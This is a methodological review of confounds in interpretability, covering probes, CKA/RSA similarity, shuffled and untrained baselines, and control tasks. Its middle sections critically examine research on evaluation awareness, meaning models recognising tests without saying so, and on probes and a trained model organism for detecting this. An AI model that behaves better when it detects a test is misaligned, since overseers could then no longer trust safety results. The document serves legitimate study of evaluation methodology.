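*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on Qwen3-14B's activations at the last prompt token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. But each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so the probe could have learned to distinguish either the types of reasoning or the datasets.

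αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect without αNLI, so the number of options was not the only cue. Among other differences, LogiQA puts a passage before each question, and ARC is about science.

The probe's near-chance accuracy in the early layers does not rule out that it relied on format. Every prompt ended with the same words, so the last token carried no information about the dataset until attention heads moved it there, and information about format can take as many layers to reach that position as information about meaning.

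Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove everything in the activations that the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response could predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained all of the separation. The result doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because each type of reasoning had its own dataset. Removing the differences between datasets also removed any differences between types of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented all three types. No later correction can fix this, since the two labels always occur together. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed real signal.

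Chat markers, the special tokens that a chat template puts around each message, can also become linked to a label if only one dataset supplies a system message, which gives the model general instructions. While working on *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that saving a file with a different invisible line-ending character changed the tokens enough to reverse the sign of a main result. Besides probes, the problem affects function vectors, which are activations that make a model perform a task and can change with question format.

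### Crossing format with the property

Researchers can separate prompt format from the property under study by collecting prompts for every combination of format and property value. Two formats and two property values give four sets of prompts. They then train a probe on some of these sets and test it on a set left out of training.

A small calculation shows why the unseen combinations matter. Suppose the property under study is whether a prompt is an evaluation or a real request. Format adds a vector of length f to each activation, pointing one way for benchmark prompts and the opposite way for casual ones. The property adds a perpendicular vector of length c, pointing one way for evaluations and the opposite way for real requests. A researcher trains on evaluations in benchmark format and real requests in casual format, then scores each prompt by the dot product of its activation with half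 the difference between the two groups' average activations. Positive scores count as evaluations.

| Prompt | Score | Counted as evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, evaluation | f² + c² | Always |
| Benchmark format, real request | f² − c² | If f > c |
| Casual format, evaluation | c² − f² | If c > f |
| Casual format, real request | −f² − c² | Never |

The probe labels the two training sets correctly whatever f and c are. It mislabels the other two whenever format has a stronger effect than the property, even if the property is clearly present in the activations. Failure on the unseen combinations therefore shows that the probe relied on format, but not that the model lacks the property. Training on equal numbers of examples from all four sets cancels format out of the averages, and the scores become c² and −c².

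The same four sets can also be used for similarity scores. Pairs with the same property in different formats serve as paraphrases, and pairs with different properties in the same format as distractors.

Length needs a separate control, because a template adds words. The usual method is to group the prompts in one set into narrow length ranges, then draw the same number of prompts in each range from the other set. Measuring length in tokens is safest, because prompts with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens.

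### A crossed test of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves better during tests would make safety results misleading. Researchers often look for statements such as "this may be a test" in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%). This is a reason to look for the recognition in activations.

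The usual probe learns to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested what such a probe detects by crossing format with context:

- Benchmark evaluations were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and arithmetic.
- Casual requests were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT.
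- Casual evaluations were the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations.
- Benchmark-style requests were ShareGPT messages that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. DeepSeek-V3 first sorted the messages by task, and rewrote only those that suited one of the three benchmarks.

The median benchmark question had 248 characters, and the median ShareGPT message had 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 ranges and sampled ShareGPT messages to match, which gave 1,076 prompts in each of these two sets. Devbunova trained logistic regression probes on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token, with a separate probe for each of ten layers from 8 to 31.

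The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. The standard probe was trained on only the first and third sets.

| Prompts | Correct label | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual first lines | Evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | 0.0 | 0.0 |
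| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |

Benchmark format raises the share of prompts that the standard probe classifies as evaluation by 97 percentage points, averaged over context, while an evaluation context raises it by only 2 points, averaged over format. The results at other layers were almost the same.

The standard probe was responding to the template rather than to formal language. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic tone but left them as free text, the probe classed almost none of them as evaluation. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites initially included answers supplied by the rewriting model, which hid part of the format effect. The probe classed only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

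### Did the second probe learn context or source?

For the probe trained on all four sets, the effects are reversed, with format having an effect of about 3 points and context about 96. Devbunova concludes that once format no longer predicts the label, the probe learns the underlying concept. But the training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so the probe could have succeeded by learning to recognize each source.

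A linear probe could do this easily. Suppose the activations contain nothing about format or context, and each source adds its own vector, perpendicular to the others. The difference between the class averages then gives both evaluation sources a positive score and both deployment sources a negative one, so every prompt gets the right label. The same would be true if the four sources were divided into two classes in any other way.

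The sources also have recognizable features. One set is entirely machine rewrites, and *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a text classifier can identify which language model wrote a text with very high accuracy. The MuTual prompts are naturally shorter than the others and stayed shorter because the length matching covered only the first two sets. They are also doubtful examples of an evaluation, since the first line of a dialogue, without the question that follows it, contains little that would reveal a test. Devbunova describes the set as a proxy. The probe's perfect score on the MuTual prompts is therefore easier to explain by their source than by their context. Each rewritten message also has an original with the same label, so a random split could put one in the training data and the other in the test data.

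The most useful held-out source would be multiple-choice questions that real users typed or pasted into a chatbot, because these are in benchmark format but no model has rewritten them. Researchers could take them from WildChat, another collection of ChatGPT conversations. If the second probe still classed these questions as deployment, DeepSeek-V3's style could not explain its low false-positive rate. If it classed them as evaluation, the apparent recovery would depend on the rewrites. A matching test on the evaluation side would use complete conversational test items from a dataset other than MuTual.

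An easier check is to train a probe on the existing data to separate benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages from MuTual lines and rewritten messages. This grouping corresponds to neither format nor context, so high accuracy would show that a probe can succeed just by recognizing the sources.

Devbunova tested both probes on 920 prompts from two unseen sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as evaluation. This fits the suspicion that the second probe had learned to recognize its four sources. Another possible explanation is that the model did not recognize these prompts as tests.

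The labels are a problem because they record where a prompt came from rather than how the model classifies it. A user's request with four lettered options looks like a test, so a model could reasonably classify it as one. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to decide whether prompts were tests and to explain why. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters and about 60% of those given by models near 12 billion. For the larger models, recalling a benchmark or reasoning about the prompt's purpose made up about 35%. Models' stated reasons may not be the real ones, but format is plausibly part of how models recognize tests. Format therefore confounds the claim that a probe detects evaluation independently of format, but not the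 claim that the model detects when a prompt looks like a benchmark.

### A study with artifact controls

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same crossed prompts to study 37 open models. They first asked the models directly whether each prompt was an evaluation, and the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts and 0.491 on the crossed set. It answered correctly for over 90% of benchmark-format evaluations but almost none of the benchmark-format requests. Its judgments therefore depended on format much as the standard probe's did.

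They also tested probes that had not trained on any of the four sources, built from the average difference between activations for prompts that described an evaluation and prompts that described deployment. In ten Gemma models, the best layer had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75, while the average over layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. This is the closest existing evidence on whether a context signal carries over to new sources, and the scores are much lower than the near-perfect accuracy of the probe trained on all four sets. Choosing the best of up to 47 layers after seeing the scores also inflates the best-layer figures.

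A pooled AUROC can still reward format if the sets differ in size. If a fraction p of the evaluation prompts and q of the deployment prompts use benchmark format, a score based only on format has an AUROC of

0.5 + (p − q) / 2

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3 this is 0.60. Reporting the AUROC separately within each format avoids the problem.

The strongest result in Nayan and colleagues' study comes from another dataset, the oversight questions in the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). They trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations for the original prompts and tested it on altered versions. The model's accuracy in recognizing evaluations fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.983 and 0.991. They conclude that the representation persists when the prompt format changes.

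The alterations were too small to show this. One version added instructions about the answer's layout to the end of every prompt, and the other two added a notice at the beginning that the model was being tested. All three kept the original text, including any wording that distinguished the two classes. Nayan and colleagues also paraphrased the prompts, which would have been a better test, but they list no probe score for that version.

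The original wording is enough to separate the classes. Noël trained a classifier on word counts from the 400 SAD prompts, without any model activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated a test, while "write", "message" and "me" indicated a real request. A text-only baseline like this, or one built from short word sequences, shows that a score of 0.98 on this dataset adds little beyond the wording.

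Nayan and colleagues also found that adding an evaluation direction to three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its AUROC for recognizing tests from 0.676 to 0.552, while adding a random vector gave 0.685. But when they reversed the vectors, AUROC fell about as much with the random one (to 0.608) as with the evaluation one (to 0.601). Even a clear effect would show only that the model uses the direction, which could still represent benchmark format.

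### Pairs that differ in a few words

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried to control for prompt format when building their probe. They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research, each pair matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair contained a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other a phrase such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, they averaged the differences between the paired prompts' last-token activations to get a direction.

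They then tested whether this direction separated 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, from 100 WildChat messages. In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. They also steered four of the models toward the evaluation end of the direction. In three, this increased how often the outputs mentioned being evaluated. In the fourth, Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular across layers and many settings produced empty outputs.

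Matching the pairs leaves two problems. First, the words for "user" and "evaluator" still differ within the pairs, so the direction may represent those words or the kinds of text in which they appear. Second, the test sets were not matched. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, but they think such features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the pairs hold style and content fixed. However, a direction that doesn't represent evaluation could still score well on this test if it correlated with some other difference between the datasets.

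Heidari and colleagues' control used random directions, which had AUROCs near 0.5. Random directions should average about 0.5 even if many of them separate the datasets well, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. Noël ran a stricter control on similar published probes for four Qwen2.5 models, building new directions from the same prompt pairs but randomly choosing which prompt in each pair to label as the evaluation. Like the original analysis, this control used the best layer. These meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, measured as distance from 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, their AUROCs were about 0.70 to 0.72, slightly above the published probe's 0.69. Noël's control used SAD prompts and counted separation in either direction, so it doesn't refute Heidari and colleagues' result, but it shows that a best-layer AUROC just above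 0.7 can be weak evidence.

Their own results for Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, also give reason for doubt. The last-token score was above chance only in the earliest layers. Averaging over all tokens produced a signal in the middle layers, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. The threshold and orientation that worked for GSM8K and another benchmark, TruthfulQA, were backwards for MASK. A direction that places some benchmarks at the evaluation end and another at the deployment end is probably tracking a difference between the datasets.

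Donnelly and colleagues tested a direction from the same 16 pairs within individual datasets. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and labeled each prompt by whether the symbol appeared. They then measured how well the direction predicted the symbol from activations before the answer. Its AUROC was 0.477 on WildChat, and 0.494 and 0.443 on two sets of prompts about evaluation awareness.

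It reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. But every BBH prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Staying within one dataset therefore doesn't remove format differences if the dataset contains several templates.

A probe trained on examples of the original model's reasoning did better on WildChat, with an AUROC of 0.794. The dataset can't explain that result, though some WildChat messages may look more like test questions than others. The specially trained model responded mainly to such cues, producing the symbol for 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of HarmBench prompts. This supports the idea that Devbunova's probes missed the safety prompts because the model had not recognized them as tests.

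Noël measured how much the wording within the pairs matters by writing six descriptions of an evaluation and six of deployment, then placing all 36 combinations around identical task text. Directions built with the same descriptions but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while those built with different descriptions averaged 0.37. Depending on the descriptions, the correlation between a Qwen2.5 model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. That calculation used only four models, but the correlation's sign also varied with the descriptions in a set of six Qwen3 models.

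Adding tasks cannot fix this, because the disagreement comes from the descriptions. Noël estimates that reliably comparing models takes about nine pairs of descriptions, assuming the models really differ as much as published scores suggest.

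## Removing input similarity from the score

Renaming, paraphrasing and crossing format with the property all require new or altered texts, which is sometimes impossible. Brain recordings, for instance, exist only for the sentences or pictures that people saw in the scanner. A researcher who cannot change the inputs can still measure how similar they are and remove that similarity's contribution from the score.

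### Regressing out an input matrix

Cui and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. Build a similarity matrix K⁰ from the inputs alone, without using either model. For images, this compares the pixels.
2. Build a similarity matrix for each model from its activations at the layer under study. Call these K₁ and K₂.
3. Find the multiple of K⁰ that best fits each model's matrix, and subtract it.
4. Compare the two remainders with CKA or RSA.

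The third step is a linear regression without an intercept. For the first model it gives

D₁ = K₁ − α₁K⁰, with α₁ = ⟨K⁰, K₁⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩

where ⟨K⁰, K₁⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The second model's remainder, D₂, has the same form. The formula for CKA is

CKA(K₁, K₂) = tr(K₁HK₂H) / √(tr(K₁HK₁H) × tr(K₂HK₂H))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H is the centering matrix, which removes row and column averages. The corrected score uses D₁ and D₂ in place of K₁ and K₂. CKA requires matrices without negative eigenvalues, but the subtraction can create them, so Cui and colleagues set any negative eigenvalues to zero before computing the score. For RSA, which doesn't require this step, they use squared distances instead of similarities, subtract the fitted input distances, and compute the rank correlation between the remainders.

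### A calculation with three pairs

Suppose three pairs of inputs have the similarities below. The last two columns show what remains of each model's similarities after the subtraction.

| Pair | Inputs | Model A | Model B | Remainder of A | Remainder of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 | −0.01 |

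The two multiples are

α_A = (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.8² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.83 / 0.69 ≈ 1.20

α_B = (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.69 = 0.73 / 0.69 ≈ 1.06

Before the correction, the two models' similarities correlate at about 0.71, mostly because both are high for the first pair, whose inputs are also very similar. After the correction, the remainders correlate at about −0.09. Model A's largest remainder is on the third pair, and model B's is on the second.

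Three pairs only illustrate the arithmetic. The rank correlation in this example is 0.5 both before and after the correction. If the regression includes an intercept, the corrected correlation is exactly −1, because with three pairs it can only be 1 or −1. The version with an intercept is the ordinary partial correlation,

(r_AB − r_AK × r_BK) / √((1 − r_AK²)(1 − r_BK²))

where r_AK is the correlation between model A's similarities and the inputs'. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, call this partial RSA.

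The intercept also matters in real data. Without one, the regression predicts zero model similarity for any pair with zero input similarity, which is wrong for a model in which almost any two texts have a cosine of 0.9. If the researcher first centers both the inputs and the activations, as is usual for CKA with dot products, each similarity matrix averages zero and an intercept changes nothing.

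### Results for images and languages

Cui and colleagues made two randomized copies of a network trained on ImageNet by adding heavy noise to every weight. The copies should have had little in common, but their first layers had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After the correction, the randomized pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

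That comparison used 20 images and one layer. In a larger test, they trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how many were significantly more similar to the ImageNet network than randomized networks were to one another. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how the networks were randomized, while corrected CKA identified all 50. In the last four blocks, neither version identified more than 4%. The correction also barely improved predictions of which networks would have similar accuracy on distorted images, raising the rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

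For language, they trained separate copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, to rate the similarity of sentences in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected a copy to stay closer to the original model if its language was more like English. To measure how alike two languages were, they trained a classifier to tell their sentences apart and used its error. The rank correlation between this measure and uncorrected CKA was −0.358, slightly opposite to what they expected, while the correlation with corrected CKA was 0.924.

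The change is large, but it is based on four languages. The copies' performance on the task also ranked in the same order as the languages' similarity to English, from best in English to worst in Russian, so the corrected score could reflect how well the training went. It is also unclear why distance from English should predict how much a multilingual model changes.

### Choosing an input matrix for text

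Text has no equivalent of pixels, and Cui and colleagues do not specify how they measured the similarity of their sentences. Sentence similarity can be measured in at least three ways.

| Input matrix | What it captures | What it misses | What else it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Shared words, punctuation and line breaks | Word order, and related words such as "cat" and "dog" | Topic, if texts on the same topic share words |
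| Static word vectors | Shared and related words | Word order and layout | Much of the similarity in word meaning |
| First-layer activations | Shared tokens, their positions and some context | Surface effects that appear only in later layers | Any meaning that the first layer has already added |

Token counts are the most direct measure of surface overlap. The researcher represents each text as a list of counts, one per vocabulary item, and compares the lists. This measure is almost useless when each input is a single word, because two different words usually share no tokens.

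In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with 5,000 English nouns and used static fastText vectors instead. Across eight models, the fastText similarities had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the similarities in the models' activations. The correlation was 0.74 when each model was compared with the average similarity matrix of the other seven. Subtracting fastText similarities would therefore leave most of what the models share.

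Schiekiera and colleagues used prediction instead of subtracting a matrix. They tested whether a model's own judgments of which words are related could help predict the similarities in its activations. Predictions from fastText, BERT and the other models explained 56.9% of the variance on average, and adding the model's judgments raised this to 58.7%. The predictions were tested only on pairs of words that were absent from the training pairs. The baseline is strict because the other models' matrix already includes any effect of wording, and any meaning, that all the models share.

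First-layer activations are the broadest of the three. Schiekiera and colleagues left the embeddings out of their analysis because these mostly reflect word identity, which also makes them suitable as an input matrix. In the first layer, attention begins to add context, so a researcher who subtracts that layer's similarities is testing what the later layers contributed.

### Token counts and brain responses to scenes

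Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla used a token-count matrix as a baseline. They gave language models the captions of photographs that eight people had viewed during brain scans, then used RSA to compare the models' activations with activity in each brain region. The match was best in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region involved in seeing people and animals.

The researchers repeated the analysis using only counts of the tokens in each caption. The alignment peaked in the same region. It correlated at 0.78 with the alignment of the models' first layers and at 0.68 with that of their best layers. Splitting the captions at spaces instead of using the models' tokenizers gave a similar map. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla conclude that the match largely reflects which words the captions contain and depends little on syntax or how words combine.

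The people in the scanner saw pictures, so the tokens cannot have affected their brains. Token counts match brain activity because words such as "dog" name what is in the picture. The token-count control therefore weakens the claim that the models' match with brain activity depends on how they process sentences, but the match could still reflect real content. These correlations compare two sets of alignment scores without removing token counts from either. Partial RSA with the token-count matrix as the control would measure what the models add beyond token counts.

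### Removing too much or too little

Texts with similar meanings tend to use similar words, so subtracting the wording also subtracts some of the meaning. Suppose each model's similarities are the sum of a wording part, a meaning part and noise, and that wording and meaning have a correlation of r across the pairs. A regression on wording, with an intercept, then removes a fraction r² of the variance in the meaning part. If the noise has the same variance as the meaning part and is independent in the two models, the corrected correlation between two models that represent exactly the same meanings is

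(1 − r²) / (2 − r²)

The corrected score is 0.50 when wording and meaning are unrelated, 0.34 when r is 0.7 and 0.16 when r is 0.9. The models represent meaning equally well in all three cases, and only the choice of texts differs. At r = 1 the correction leaves only noise, as happened when Sahoo and colleagues removed dataset differences from prompts in which each type of reasoning had its own dataset. Researchers with a table of which inputs share a meaning can correlate it with the input matrix beforehand. If the correlation is high, a low corrected score is weak evidence that the models lack the meaning.

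The correction can also remove too little, because it assumes that similarity in the model rises in proportion to similarity in the input. Suppose two models respond only to wording, and each one's similarity is the square of the input similarity. Both models would then have similarities of 0.64, 0.04 and 0.01 for the three pairs above. Subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the input similarities leaves 0.04, −0.11 and −0.07 in both, so the corrected correlation is 1 even though it comes entirely from wording.

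Cui and colleagues checked for this by adding higher powers of the input similarity to the regression. In one image network the fit hardly improved, apart from a slight gain in deep layers. The check can't detect influences that the input matrix omits. If a language model gives rare words more weight than common ones and the token counts don't, part of the wording effect will remain no matter which powers of the count-based similarity are added.

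They suspect that the input's effect on deep layers is too complicated for a single subtraction to remove, so they tried regressing out the previous layer's matrix instead. For RSA, this raised the average share of related networks identified from about 25% to 38% or 45%, depending on the randomization method. The results for CKA were mixed. But subtracting the previous layer also discards whatever the network had computed by that point. This problem is likely to be worse in transformers, where each layer adds to the residual stream and most of one layer's similarity structure carries over to the next.

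### Shuffled data as a baseline

A similarity score can be well above zero even when two sets of activations are unrelated. To find out how high the score would be by chance, a researcher can shuffle one set so that each activation is paired with one from a different text, then recompute the score.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) applied this check to brain data. Rahbar trained Pythia language models on 627 sentences, with an added objective that rewarded high CKA between the model's activations and the brain responses of people who had read the same sentences. In the smallest model, CKA reached 0.34, compared with 0.10 without the added objective. That looks strong, since the brain responses of two independent halves of the participants had a CKA of only about 0.54 with each other.

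Rahbar then repeated the training with the brain responses shuffled across sentences, and again with random noise in their place. Both versions scored 0.31 against the real brain data. Across three model sizes, training on these meaningless targets reproduced 83% to 92% of the score. The remaining 0.03 to 0.07 depended on pairing each sentence with the right brain response. This remainder was statistically reliable but brought no detectable improvement in grammar.

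The number of dimensions is part of the explanation. Rahbar had reduced the brain data to 128 dimensions, and the shuffled data had a CKA of 0.204 with the real data before any model was involved, which is almost exactly 128 / 627. With 32, 64 and 256 dimensions, the chance score also matched k / n, for k dimensions and n sentences. If the data vary equally in all k dimensions, each similarity matrix acts as a projection onto k of n possible directions, and two random projections of this kind overlap by k / n on average. Real data do not vary equally in every dimension, so Rahbar presents the match as a measured regularity. A CKA of 0.2 can therefore arise by chance alone when the data have many dimensions and there are few texts.

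*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shuffles the pairings many times, recomputes the similarity each time, and takes a high value from the results as the threshold for chance. It then rescales the score so that this threshold becomes zero and the maximum stays the same. This is meant to make models of different widths and depths comparable.

Shuffling does not control for surface tokens, because breaking the match between texts destroys shared wording and shared meaning together. A score far above the shuffled baseline shows that two models arrange the same texts in similar ways, but the wording of the texts could be the cause. Checking for this still requires the input matrix.

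The shuffling must also move whole texts, not individual pairs. A set of 100 texts has 4,950 pairs, but each text appears in 99 of them, so the pairs are not independent. In a second experiment, Rahbar tested whether changing a model's activations along a direction learned from one language affected its grammar less in more distant languages. Shuffling the 272 language pairs gave p = 0.0006, but shuffling the 17 languages gave p = 0.155, which is not significant.

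### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another baseline is the similarity score from running the same texts through a network with the same tokenizer and architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, so any similarity it shows must come from the inputs and the architecture. A trained model's score needs to exceed this baseline before anyone credits it to learning.

The result depends on how the researcher randomizes the weights. Cui and colleagues compared their 50 related networks with networks that had added noise and with networks whose weights were shuffled within each layer. In the third block, ordinary CKA identified none of the related networks when the comparison was with the noisy networks, and all of them when it was with the shuffled networks.

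An untrained network's similarity matrix can also serve as an input matrix. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares small language models with the brains of people learning Brocanto2, an artificial language. Its regression uses matrices from four trained models to predict the differences between brain responses, along with matrices for an untrained model, sentence length and experimental block. The regression then attributes to each trained model only what the other matrices cannot explain. Wording effects that arise during training remain, however, because the untrained model doesn't have them.

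Experiments on untrained networks have also exposed a weakness in how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. One common method has a language model describe when a feature is active, then measures how well the description predicts the feature's activity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on randomized versions of the same models. In many settings, descriptions of features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations of both about equally accurately.

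A likely reason for the high scores is that a random transformer adds to each token's embedding without erasing the token's identity, so a feature can respond to one word and be easy to describe. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores alone do not show that the model learned and uses the features, and they recommend routinely using a randomized baseline.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar comparison for one layer of Pythia-1B. The trained model's features again had only slightly better description scores than the random model's, but they did much better on most tests that use labeled data, such as predicting a property of the text from a few features. A random baseline can therefore show which tests respond to learning. One labeled test favored the random model, but it measures the change in a probe's accuracy, and the random model's probes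 started from much lower accuracy.

### Removing word-form directions

The methods so far adjust or calibrate scores. A researcher can also remove word identity from the activations before computing any score, which also works for a single model and for probes. For 62 words with synonyms, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the synonym's average activation from the word's. Since the two words share a meaning, the difference should mostly reflect the word form. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, and removed those directions from each activation, just as Acevedo and colleagues removed the direction of an average.

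They measured the effect on the gap between pairs that share only a word and pairs that share only a sense, and on the ratio R_lex described earlier. Both values are averages over layers.

| Directions removed | Gap in GPT-2 | R_lex in GPT-2 | Gap in Pythia-1B | R_lex in Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
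| 50 | −0.028 | Below 0 | −0.032 | Below 0 |

Ait Hou and Hwa say that removing 20 directions reduced the gap by 37% to 51%, but those percentages match the fall in R_lex. The gap itself shrank by 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. Twenty directions are less than 1% of the dimensions in either model, so a small part of the activation accounts for much of the word effect.

The reversal at 50 directions does not prove that the confound is gone, although they treat it as proof. A negative gap, like a negative R_lex, means only that a shared word now raises similarity less than a shared sense does, so the word effect may still be there.

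The method is also partly circular. It removes the directions that separate words from their synonyms, then tests whether words have become less distinct from their synonyms. The 62 differences span at most 62 directions, so removing 50 removes most of what distinguishes these particular words, including any real difference in meaning between imperfect synonyms. A fair test would use words that weren't used to find the directions, and would compare the result with the effect of removing other directions of similar variance.

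The paper also appears to have the signs wrong in its account of how the gap closed. It reports that removing the directions made same-word pairs more similar and synonyms less similar, which would have widened the gap. Reversing the signs of both changes reproduces the reported gaps almost exactly in five of the six cases. If the signs are wrong, synonyms became more similar, as expected after removing word form.

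Finding the directions requires a list of synonyms. When Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the synonyms with each word's nearest neighbors in GPT-2's embeddings, the resulting directions overlapped with the synonym-based ones by only 0.19 to 0.25. That is well above the 0.026 expected by chance, but too low for one set to replace the other.

### Equivalent networks with different matrices

Shared inputs can make unrelated networks look alike. Conversely, *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two networks that do the same job equally well can have different similarity matrices. Subtracting the input matrix does not remove this difference.

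Their simplest example has four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each responds most strongly to its own preferred direction, and these are spaced 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ doesn't affect how well the network works, since a later layer can still recover every direction perfectly. But the similarity between two inputs at right angles is sin φ × cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. For four inputs spaced evenly around the circle, the CKA between the 0-degree and 45-degree networks is about 0.82, even though the two are equivalent.

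The correction subtracts the same amount from both networks' similarity matrices, because turning the neurons does not change the inputs. In this example, α is 0.5 for both networks. After the subtraction, the network at 0 degrees has a similarity of 0.5 for opposite inputs and 0 for inputs at right angles, while the network at 45 degrees has 0.5 for every pair. The difference between the two matrices is unchanged.

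Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in 1,000 small networks that they trained to reproduce rotated images of a handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell as the offset between their preferred directions grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The offset was not clearly related to how accurately a network reproduced the images. In the circle example, the effect shrinks as the number of neurons grows, as long as each neuron still responds to a wide range of directions.

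The experiments do not include text. The closest equivalent in text is probably renaming a program's variables consistently, which leaves its behavior unchanged. The proof requires every version of an input to be equally likely, but programmers call a running total "total" far more often than they call it an unrelated word. The proof therefore does not apply directly to code, but a low CKA between two code models is still weak evidence that they process programs differently.

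## Checking what a probe has learned

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it may learn which words go with which label instead of the property under study. Probes for variable roles could rely on nearby code, for example, and the standard probe for evaluation awareness that Devbunova tested relied on prompt format. Researchers can find out in several ways how much of a probe's accuracy comes from such cues.

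### How a probe memorizes words

Suppose a probe must label each word in a sentence as a noun or a verb. In the ten-token example, the activation at each position contains the token's own vector, which is perpendicular to every other token's vector. Call these vectors t₁ to tₙ for the n words in the training data, and let y be +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb. A linear probe can then use the weights

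w = y₁t₁ + y₂t₂ + … + yₙtₙ

The dot product of w with the activation for word i is yᵢ, because all the other terms are zero, so the probe labels every training word correctly without using its context. It would do equally well with random labels, as long as each word always had the same label. For a word absent from the training data, the score is 0, so the probe can only guess.

Exact memorization of this kind requires as many dimensions as there are words, and real models have far more vocabulary items than dimensions. But common words make up much of any text, so a probe can score well by memorizing only the common ones. A probe with a hidden layer can memorize more words than a linear one.

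### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can memorize by giving it a task it can learn only by memorizing.

1. Give each word type, meaning each distinct word, a random label from the real task. Draw common labels more often, so that their frequencies stay similar.
2. Apply that label to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. If "love" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
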